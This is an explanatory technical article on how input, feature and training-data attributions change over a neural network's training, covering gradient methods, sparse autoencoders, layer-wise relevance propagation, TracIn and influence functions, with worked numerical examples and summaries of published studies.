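# Tracking how attributions of model outputs change over the course of training

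## Three kinds of attribution and why the answer changes as a model trains

In machine learning, an attribution is a set of scores showing how much each of several things contributed to a model's output. These may be parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image, quantities the model computes on the way to its output, or examples in its training data. Most attribution methods assume a finished model, but training changes a model many thousands of times, and an attribution computed for one version may not hold for the next.

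People who follow attributions through training mostly want to know how a behaviour arose, and to catch bad behaviour early. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that explaining one of its outputs is a narrower task than explaining why it came to behave that way. This matters in practice because a developer who watches the process can still change it. If a model is starting to memorise sensitive text, the developer can adjust the data before the text is firmly memorised, and if a bias is forming, the developer can rebalance the data mix. An attribution could in principle identify the data or the internal feature responsible.

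### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

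The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss rises if that weight goes up a little while the others stay put. Moving the weights against their slopes therefore lowers the loss, at least if the move is small. The plainest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does this with one example or a small batch of examples at a time:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

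Here θₜ is the weights at step t, z is the training example, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD is one, but large language models typically use more elaborate ones such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. This complicates attribution because an example's effect on the current update also depends on earlier batches, as Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They still derive their per-example formula for plain SGD as a tractable approximation, and this is common practice.

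A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often use to study training, comes with 154 checkpoints per run, at step 0, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of text, so the model trains on about a million sequences between two neighbouring late checkpoints, and the weights in between are not saved. The trajectory is the whole sequence of weights from initialisation to the end of training. The query is what an attribution explains, either a particular output or the loss on a chosen example.

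### Inputs, features and training examples

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use one notation for attribution to inputs, to internal components and to training data. They argue that three research communities developed these kinds of attribution separately while relying on much the same techniques. The most direct technique is to remove something and measure how the output changes. This requires running the model once for each word or component removed, and retraining it for each training example removed. Gradient methods need less computation because they estimate the effect of a removal as slope times distance.

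For an input, the product of gradient and input gives

score of input i = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

where y is the output under explanation, for instance the log-probability of one answer. If the model is simply y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and each is exactly what the output would lose if that input dropped to zero. A language model represents each token as a vector, its embedding, so the product becomes a dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add) between the embedding and the gradient. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, scores every token of a question against every answer option in this way. It needs one forward pass through the network, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes together.

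Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can fail. For example, a function might equal x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 after that. At x = 3 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, yet setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as the main weakness of gradient methods, which handle all variables at once but may miss computations that have a causal effect. The paper uses a slightly more general formula, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between a variable's value and its value on a comparison input. "Removing" a variable can then mean replacing its value with the one from the comparison input, as well as setting it to zero.

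The same formula works inside the network. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and the formula can score each number, or neuron, separately. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a high score for it explains little. Researchers therefore prefer to score features, which are directions in the space of activations that tend to represent one recognisable thing. The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

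An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list. Suppose a layer produces 512 numbers for each token. The SAE has a dictionary of several thousand directions, each of them also 512 numbers long. Its first half, the encoder, reads the activation and gives every direction a coefficient, with nearly all coefficients at zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each remaining direction by its coefficient and adds the results, and the sum should come out close to the original activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective as

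‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations h, where z is the list of coefficients and D(z) the decoder's sum. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much that matters relative to accuracy. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. In neither case does anybody tell the SAE what the features should mean. A person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name afterwards.

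With features in hand, the attribution to feature j is

score of feature j = zⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ

or activation times gradient. To rank features by importance regardless of direction, one can take absolute values and sum them over tokens, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for one of its measures.

The gradient estimate usually gets the direction of the effect right. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zeroed single SAE features in four pairings of a language model with an SAE. When the output changed, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction in 91–97% of cases. A prediction based on how the feature and the output vary together across ordinary prompts was right in only 17–35%. The size of the change is harder to predict, because the gradient itself changes as the feature is reduced to zero. The textbook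 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats high-scoring features as a shortlist to check by switching them off.

Attribution to training examples compares two gradients. A training step on example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z, θ). For a small step, the query's loss changes by its own slope times that movement, so

fall in the query's loss ≈ η ∇ℓ(z, θ) · ∇ℓ(q, θ)

where q is the query. The dot product on the right is the score. When it is positive, the two examples pull the weights in broadly the same direction and a step on z helps the query. When it is negative, the step harms it. This is the building block of TracIn, the method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. The effect of a training example on a query goes by the name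 of influence. Some papers reverse its sign, so that a negative number means help; here positive means help throughout.

### A training run of two steps

All three formulas contain a gradient, which depends on the current weights. A model with one weight is enough to show the consequences.

The model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ·x. Every example has x = 1, so the prediction is θ. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between θ and the example's target, so the gradient is θ minus the target. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

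The model first trains on an example with target 4. The gradient is 0 − 4 = −4, so the weight moves to 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. It then trains on an example with target 1. The gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, so the weight moves back to 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and training ends. The query is an example with target 3 that the model never trains on.

| Weight θ | Loss on the query | Gradient product, target 4 and query | Gradient product, target 1 and query |
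| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 4.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 (after target 4) | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 1.5 (after target 1) | 1.125 | 3.75 | −0.75 |

The last column changes sign. At θ = 0, the targets 1 and 3 are both above the weight, so a step towards 1 is also a step towards 3. Once θ has passed 1, the two examples pull it in opposite directions, so the same example, with the same target, helps early and harms later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports reversals of this kind in a small trained network.

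The early help is a property of the model at θ = 0, even though this run did not use the example at that point. If the order of the two examples is reversed, the step on target 1 moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the query's loss from 4.5 to 3.125. In the original order, the step on the same example raised the loss from 0.5 to 1.125.

Attribution to the input also changes during training. Gradient times input for this model is θ × 1, so the input's score is 0 at the start, 2 after one step and 1.5 at the end. Someone who used the score from after the first step would overstate the input's final contribution by a third. An input attribution is stale if it was computed for earlier weights than those now in use.

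The run also shows how rough the slope estimate can be. For the step on target 4, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.5 × 12 = 6, but it falls by 4. For the step on target 1, it predicts a rise of 0.5, but the true rise is 0.625. Both errors come from using the slope at the start of the step throughout the step. The errors shrink with the square of the learning rate, while the effect shrinks only in proportion to it, so the estimate is more accurate with the small steps of ordinary training.

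Another choice, separate from approximation, is whether to measure influence within the actual run or by leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example. Without target 4, the run has only the step on target 1 and ends at θ = 0.5, with a query loss of 3.125 instead of 1.125, so the example's influence is 2. In the actual run, however, the step on target 4 lowered the loss by 4. Both figures are correct. They differ because the step on target 1 has a different effect in the new run, where it starts from a weight of 0 and lowers the loss. Biderman and colleagues point out that methods based on hypothetically reshuffling the data and retraining measure something different from methods that hold the actual run fixed, and they complain that published work commonly confuses the two.

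### Surrogates and faithfulness

A surrogate is a simpler model, fitted to imitate all or part of a network, that people study instead of the network. An SAE is a surrogate for the activation at one point in the network and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. Other surrogates imitate the whole network. Some of these express its prediction in terms of the training examples, and *What is Training Data Attribution?*, an overview in the documentation of the quanda software package, lists them among the established approaches. A surrogate, like an attribution, goes out of date as the model trains. The rule "predict 2x" matched the one-weight model exactly after its first step but is off by 0.5 after its second.

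Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution or a surrogate matches what the network computes. A surrogate may reproduce the network's outputs or the reasons for them, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from confusing the two. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between the "What" of a problem, which is the relation between inputs and correct answers, and the "How", which is the cues and reasoning a system uses to reach its answer.

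Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every example collected. If a network computes 2x₁ and a surrogate computes x₁ + x₂, their outputs agree on all the data, but their attributions differ. When both inputs are 1, gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 0 for the network and 1 and 1 for the surrogate. Their outputs would differ only in an unusual case where the inputs are unequal, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the network outputs 2 and the surrogate outputs 1. A network could also shift from one rule to the other between two training checkpoints without changing its outputs on the available data, and a surrogate judged only by its outputs would seem as accurate as before.

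Barez and colleagues use separate measures for attributions and surrogates. For attributions, they intervene on each component, for instance by replacing its activation with a reference value, and report the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of the interventions. For surrogates that reconstruct activations, they use loss recovery, which measures how much of the network's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than wiping the activation out, and 1 means performance is fully preserved. If the original loss is 3, wiping the activation out raises it to 8, and the reconstruction gives 3.5, the recovery is 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. Loss recovery only measures the effect on outputs, so the individual features in the reconstruction could still be a poor guide to which parts of the computation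 matter.

Predicting a model's internal features more accurately does not guarantee better predictions of its outputs. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how switching off one SAE feature changes the features at the next layer of a small Pythia model. The usual gradient prediction assumes that the set of active features stays the same. Allowing for features that switch on or off cut the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li wrote the improved coefficients back into the model, they predicted the change in its output less accurately than the old ones did. That test used only one task, subject-verb agreement, and one pair of SAEs, so the result may not generalize.

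### Three ways to keep an attribution current

The simplest remedy for staleness is to recompute the attribution at each checkpoint. In the two-step run, this gives the sequence 3, −1, −0.75 for the example with target 1. The method needs only the saved weights, and it shows any reversal from one checkpoint to the next, but not what happened between them. The computation grows with the number of checkpoints and, for training data, also with the number of examples, since each example needs its own gradient at each checkpoint. The attribution method must also respond to the weights. Barez and colleagues note that some input-attribution methods turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters. Such a method would give the same scores at every checkpoint, whatever the model had learned.

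Another way is to keep a surrogate and update it. Instead of fitting a new SAE at every checkpoint, one continues training the old one on activations from the new weights. This saves computation and, more importantly, makes features easier to compare across checkpoints. SAEs fitted to the same activations from different random starting points can end up with substantially different features, so two unrelated fits at two checkpoints would differ even if the network had not changed. With an updated surrogate, feature 300 is more likely to remain the same feature. The risk, as in the example with two inputs, is that the updated surrogate may match the network's outputs again but for increasingly different reasons.

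The third kind of attribution adds up contributions over the course of training. Each training step changes the query's loss, and this method credits the change to the example used in that step. In the two-step run, the example with target 4 earns 4 and the example with target 1 earns −0.625. The total is 3.375, exactly the fall in the query's loss from 4.5 to 1.125. Pruthi and colleagues prove that the credits always add up to the total fall in loss when each step uses a single example, because the intermediate losses cancel. Using gradient products in place of the true changes gives credits of 6 and −0.5, which total 5.5. The match is then only approximate, and it is poor with steps this large. Because the sum describes the whole run rather than the model at one point, it doesn't go out of date in the ordinary sense. It can also hide what happened during the run, since an example that helps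 at one step and does equal harm at another gets a total of zero, the same as an example that never mattered.

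## Attribution to the input at successive checkpoints

Recomputing an input attribution at a new checkpoint takes little compute, but comparing the resulting maps is harder. Many of the studies that make this comparison use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of the plain product of gradient and input. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

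### Passing relevance back through a network

LRP starts from the value of the output and divides it up, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Each neuron holds an amount called its relevance and passes all of it back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times the weight connecting it to neuron j. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above. No relevance is lost between layers, so the relevances within each layer add up to the output.

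Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ = 3, and the output is h₁ + 2h₂ = 10. h₁ contributes 4 to the output and h₂ contributes 6, so these are their scores. The two inputs contribute equally to h₁, so each receives 2 of its 4. They contribute 2 and 1 to h₂, so they receive 4 and 2 of its 6. The final scores are 6 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which add up to the output of 10.

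This network is linear and has only positive weights, and gradient times input would give the same scores. Negative contributions can inflate the scores. If a neuron's value of 1 is the sum of +10 and −9, the rule assigns ten times the neuron's relevance to one input and minus nine times to the other. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid this by counting only positive contributions. All scores are then positive and can be read as percentages, but they omit evidence against the output. They chose this version partly because the patterns looked unreasonable when negative contributions were included.

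*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to a neuron's summed input, pass relevance through unchanged. Other nonlinear parts of a language model, such as attention, need their own rules. A recent variant, AttnLRP, gives up exact conservation for more faithful scores. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute AttnLRP as gradient times input with a modified backward pass, which takes about as much compute as plain gradient times input.

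### When the output itself has grown

Because the attribution scores add up to the output, their total grows when the output grows. The output is usually a logit, the number a model gives a class or token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If the logit of one answer rises from 4 at checkpoint A to 10 at checkpoint B, the total of its attribution scores also rises from 4 to 10.

| Token | Score at A | Share at A | Score at B | Share at B |
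| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 3.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 25% | 4.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 15% | 2.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

Token 1's raw score rises by half, although its share of the output falls from 50% to 30%. Token 4's score more than doubles, but its share does not increase. Dividing each score by the total removes the overall growth, and Voita and colleagues do this by treating every logit as if it were 1.

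Dividing by the total is unreliable when scores have both signs. Scores of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares would be 50 and −49. Tan and colleagues instead divide by the largest score, after excluding the opening token and other formatting tokens, which often receive very large scores whatever the text. Dividing by the largest score preserves the relative sizes of the scores but makes every value depend on one token, so if the top score doubles and nothing else changes, all the others seem to halve. Both methods hide how strong the preference was, so a study should report the logit alongside the map.

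### Measures for comparing two maps

Spearman's rank correlation depends only on how the tokens rank by score. It is 1 when the order is the same in both maps and −1 when it is reversed. In the table, only tokens 1 and 2 swap places, which gives 0.8. In a prompt of thousands of tokens, most scores are close to zero and their order is largely noise, which can lower the correlation even if the important tokens stay the same. Counting how many of the top k tokens at A are still in the top k at B avoids this problem, but the result depends on k. In the table, the overlap is zero for k = 1 and complete for k = 2.

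For prompts with clear parts, one can add up the shares in each part. If tokens 1 and 2 are the instruction, its share falls from 75% to 70%, but this total hides the larger shift between the two tokens.

Entropy measures how widely the relevance spreads:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of token i. It is 0 if one token has everything and 2 bits if four tokens have a quarter each. The value is 1.74 at A and 1.85 at B, so the map has become slightly more diffuse. Entropy ignores which tokens hold the relevance, and shuffling the shares would leave it unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(B) log₂ [pᵢ(B)/pᵢ(A)], does compare token by token. It is 0.13 bits here and would be zero only for identical maps. For images, *COSE* (2023) compares maps from successive training states by structural similarity, which looks at local patterns instead of single pixels.

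All these measures assume that both maps explain the same output. Voita and colleagues explain whichever word the current checkpoint ranks first, so two of their maps for the same position may explain different words.

### Games, translation and image classifiers

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP to follow a network as it learns the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For each object, the paper divides the mean relevance of its pixels by the mean relevance of the whole frame and averages the result over six training runs. The early maps centred on controlling the ball. The paddle then gained relevance, followed by the corners of the field, where the network was by then digging tunnels through the wall.

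Voita and colleagues measured how much the source sentence and the translation so far each contributed to each translated word. They trained on a million English–French sentence pairs. At first the source's share fell and relevance became concentrated on fewer tokens. Both trends then reversed, and in a slow third stage the source's share began to fall again. Most of the change happened in about the first 20,000 batches. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the reversals.

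*Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks* (2023) is an early systematic study of image classifiers. Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues computed maps during training with LRP and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight and combine the outputs of a late layer into a coarse heat map. The overall size of the scores rose and their entropy fell both on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), where the network fitted well, and on CIFAR10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), where it slightly overfitted, doing better on its training images than on new ones. A sharpening map is therefore not evidence that a network is learning something general. The rise in size is also weak evidence of any other change in the network, since growing logits alone could produce it. These findings rest mainly on LRP, because the Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give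 significant results.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 90 checkpoints from three types of image network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. As accuracy rose, Grad-CAM maps became sparser in VGG16, the simplest network, and to a lesser extent in ResNet50, with no clear trend in the more modern ConvNeXt. The maps also became more sensitive to small changes in the image, most of all in VGG16 and ResNet50. (The abstract reports lower sensitivity for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but the results section shows it rising.) The correlation between a region's score and the effect of removing that region had no consistent trend in any of the three networks, so maps can look more focused late in training without being more faithful.

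Changes in attribution are easier to interpret when it is known independently which inputs are useful. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) tracks a small network that sorts elliptic curves into two classes using one number for each prime, and rescales each attribution map by its largest value. After one pass through the data, the map was noise. By the fourth, it was smooth, and the map for one class was roughly the negative of the map for the other. Over training, attribution shifted towards primes below about 2,000, where the two classes differ most clearly in the data itself.

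### Post-training checkpoints of Olmo-3

Tan and colleagues applied input attribution to mistakes made by Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with about 7 billion parameters. Its post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct.

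For each mistake, they explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one:

Δℓ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

Anything that raises the logits of the wrong and correct tokens equally cancels out. Prompt tokens with positive scores favour the mistake, and those with negative scores favour the correct token. A logit difference of 1 makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as probable as the correct one, and the selection procedure drops pairs with smaller differences. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B writes a comma even though the prompt forbids them. The word "commas" in the instruction gets no negative score in that model, but it gets a clear one in the larger Qwen3-4B.

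The Olmo-3 experiment began with failures on IFEval, a test of instruction following, at step 1,000 of SFT. Tan and colleagues kept the same cases and token pairs and recomputed the scores at eight checkpoints during SFT, one after DPO and three during RLVR. The average logit difference fell steadily. They also summed the normalised scores separately over the instruction (the constraints), the query (the task) and the answer written so far.

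The largest shift occurred between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and a second occurred between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both came mostly from the query and the answer so far, whose scores moved away from favouring the mistake. The instruction's score fell more evenly. DPO lowered the scores of all three segments further from their values at the end of SFT, at step 43,000, and RLVR changed them only modestly.

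Tan and colleagues conclude that early SFT makes the model more responsive to the task and less likely to continue its own text on superficial grounds. They give two reasons for the small effect of RLVR. First, IFEval tests instruction following, which SFT targets more directly, while RLVR mainly trains multi-step reasoning. Second, RLVR comes last, after SFT has corrected many of the failures. The experiment cannot separate the two reasons. A new set of failures collected at the end of SFT would be a fairer test of what RLVR changes.

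The timing of the shifts in relevance is weaker evidence than it looks. The scores are a breakdown of Δℓ, so when Δℓ falls, some scores must fall too, and dividing by the largest score cannot change the sign of their total. The shifts should therefore line up with the drops in Δℓ, and the new information is how the fall is divided between the segments. Selection may also explain part of the first drop, because the cases are ones the model got wrong at step 1,000, and some of those mistakes would probably have disappeared by the next checkpoint through ordinary fluctuation. Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop after step 8,000.

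The scores themselves did well in a separate test on 60 failures from the Qwen3 models. Masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the mistake took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The choice of correct token affected the scores somewhat. When Tan and colleagues tried three alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. Neither test covered the Olmo-3 checkpoints.

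### Running averages for models that learn from a stream

Some models, such as those that predict electricity prices, update after every new observation and may never store the full data. Their feature importance scores soon become outdated, and recomputing them from scratch after each observation is too slow. Incremental feature importance updates the scores along with the model. A "feature" here is an input variable, not a direction inside a network, and its score describes its importance across many predictions.

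Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, measure how much the prediction gets worse when a variable takes its value from an earlier observation. Call this increase in error λₜ. A single measurement is very noisy, so they keep a running average:

φₜ = (1 − α) φₜ₋₁ + α λₜ

If the current estimate is 0.2, the new measurement is 1.0 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. With a larger α, the estimate follows changes faster but is noisier. The usual conversion sets α = 2/(N + 1) for a window of N observations. The table shows what happens when a variable's true importance jumps from 0 to 1, if single measurements have independent, zero-mean errors with a standard deviation of 1.

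| α | Equivalent window N | Steps until the estimate averages 0.9 | Remaining noise (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 19 | 22 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 230 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 2,302 | 0.02 |

Cutting the noise to about a third makes the delay roughly ten times longer. In their experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues found values of α between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. They prove that for a fixed model the bias shrinks towards zero as (1 − α)ᵗ. For a changing model, their bound on the bias has an extra term for how far the model's predictions have moved, and this term does not shrink with time. The scores also depend on how the replacement values are drawn. When a variable's distribution changed, drawing them evenly from the whole past gave skewed scores, while favouring recent observations gave scores close to a full recomputation.

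*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up method, uses the same running average with a different measurement. It reveals the variables to the model one at a time in random order and credits each with the resulting fall in loss. In expectation, the credits add up to the model's improvement over always predicting the average, so the scores have a natural scale even as the model improves. In a stream of electricity prices, one variable had no values for about the first 20,000 observations. The scores showed when the model began to use it, which a plot of accuracy alone would not have shown.

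Muschalik and colleagues also compared iSAGE with recomputing the scores over a sliding window. In streams with frequent changes and a window of 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for the window, even though the window method used 20 times as many model evaluations. The window weights old and new observations equally, so it mixes the periods before and after a change. These streams switched abruptly between fixed models, because computing reference scores for a model that changes at every step would have taken too much computation. The errors therefore measure how well each method recovers from a sudden switch, not how well it follows a model that learns gradually.

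## Influence of training data measured at one checkpoint at a time

In the two-step run, the gradient product estimated how one more training step on an example would affect a query. Influence functions instead estimate how the trained model would differ if the example had counted slightly more or less in the training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s for models with a single best set of weights. A network halfway through training is not at its best weights, so applying the method at each checkpoint requires changing it.

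### The classical influence function

Let L(θ) be the total loss over the training set, and suppose training has reached weights θ* where L has its minimum. Now give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves slightly, and at its new position the slope must again be zero:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

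H · dθ/dε = −∇ℓ(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives dθ/dε, the movement of the minimum per unit of extra weight. The query's loss changes by its own gradient times that movement, so the fall in the query's loss is

influence of z on q = ∇ℓ(q, θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

This is the gradient product with H⁻¹ in the middle, which divides by the curvature. The same push therefore moves the minimum farther in directions where the loss curves less. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a push of 1 moves the minimum by 0.1 in the first direction and by 10 in the second.

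In the one-weight model with targets 4 and 1, the total loss is lowest at θ = 2.5, and H is 2. The gradient is −0.5 for the query (target 3) and −1.5 for target 4, so the influence of target 4 is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. An extra weight of 0.1 on target 4 should lower the query's loss by 0.0375, and solving for the new minimum gives an actual drop of 0.033. Removing the example is equivalent to an extra weight of −1, for which the formula predicts a rise of 0.375. The true rise is 1.875, because the formula assumes a small change and this removes half the data. Removing one example among thousands fits that assumption much better.

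### Damping

The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero at θ* and that H is invertible. Partway through training, the weights are still changing, so the gradient is not zero. H is also often not invertible, even at a minimum.

Inverting H can cause problems even in a model with just two weights, a and b, that predicts a·b·x. With x = 1 and a target of 1, any pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly, such as a = b = 1 or a = 2 and b = 0.5. These minima form a curve, and the loss doesn't change along it, so the curvature in that direction is zero and inverting H would mean dividing by zero. At a = b = 0 the slope is also zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together and rises if they move in opposite directions. The curvatures in these two directions are −1 and 1, and dividing by −1 reverses the sign of the score in the first direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the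 formula as undefined for modern networks for these reasons.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, adding λ to every curvature. With λ = 1, curvatures of 10, 0.01 and 0 become 11, 1.01 and 1. The damped matrix is positive definite, and therefore invertible, as long as λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which has no negative curvatures for the usual losses. When λ is very large, H has little effect, and the result is approximately the plain gradient product divided by λ.

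*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that damping amounts to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² for moving away from the current weights. For weights that have not converged, the paper also replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's current predictions on the training set, so that the current weights minimize the new objective. The damped score then estimates how the checkpoint would change if z were given less emphasis while the weights and predictions stayed close to their current values. The paper calls this response the proximal Bregman response function, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets the score the same way for large language models.

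Bae and colleagues tested this on five networks that classify handwritten digits, removing 20 random training examples from each network's training data, one at a time. The correlation between the influence estimates and the effects of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. The correlation with the proximal response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The difference is large, although 20 removals per network is a small sample.

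Damped influence scores exclude the effect of further training by design. This makes sense for explaining a finished model, but it limits their use for following a training run, because a score computed at step 5,000 doesn't account for how later steps would alter a training example's influence.

A model with 14 million weights has a Hessian with about 200 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, the most common choice for large models, builds the approximation layer by layer from pairs of much smaller matrices. Fitting these matrices takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for every checkpoint.

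### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by replacing the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights:

p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ))

Weights with a lower total loss are more probable. Apart from a factor for prior beliefs, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data.

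Extra weight ε on example z multiplies each probability by e^(−εℓ(z, θ)), so weights that do badly on z become less probable. If the same weights tend to do badly on the query, the query's average loss falls. Differentiating that average at ε = 0 gives

change in average loss on q = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), ℓ(q, θ))

per unit of extra weight. This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF). A negative BIF means that z helps the query. To keep positive for help, the results here appear as covariances, with the published signs reversed.

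Suppose four samples of the weights give losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 on z, and 2.1, 2.2, 1.7 and 2.0 on the query. The means are 1.0 and 2.0. Multiplying the two deviations from the mean for each sample gives 0, 0.04, 0.06 and 0. The covariance is the sum of these products divided by three, one less than the number of samples, which is 0.033. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is easier to compare across checkpoints because it doesn't grow just because the losses become more variable.

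Kreer and colleagues describe a particular checkpoint θ* by adding the penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to L, which keeps the distribution near θ*. If the checkpoint is a minimum, the leading term of the covariance is the damped influence function with λ = γ. If it isn't, this equivalence no longer holds, but the covariance still exists because it needs no inverse. In that case, the distribution is centred somewhat downhill of the checkpoint.

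Samples come from a noisy form of gradient descent called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the step

θₛ₊₁ = θₛ − (η/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓ(zₖ, θₛ) + γ(θₛ − θ*) ] + noise

The sum runs over a random batch of m examples, and the factor n/m scales it up to the full training set of n. The setting β controls how strongly the losses count, γ pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and η is the step size. The noise, with variance η, keeps the weights from settling. At each step, one computes and stores the losses on all the examples of interest, then uses the stored losses to calculate the covariances.

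The BIF requires no fitting in advance. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models in the comparison, but EK-FAC was about five times faster on a small image network. EK-FAC also compares better when there are many queries, because it can reuse one fit for all of them. Lee and colleagues chose the BIF because they wanted to study many checkpoints and few examples. The BIF also gives influence between individual tokens with no extra computation, because the model already computes a loss for each token.

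At an early checkpoint, the model has not yet seen most of its training data. Lee and colleagues treat the current weight of an unseen example as 0 instead of 1, so its influence score measures sensitivity to introducing the example.

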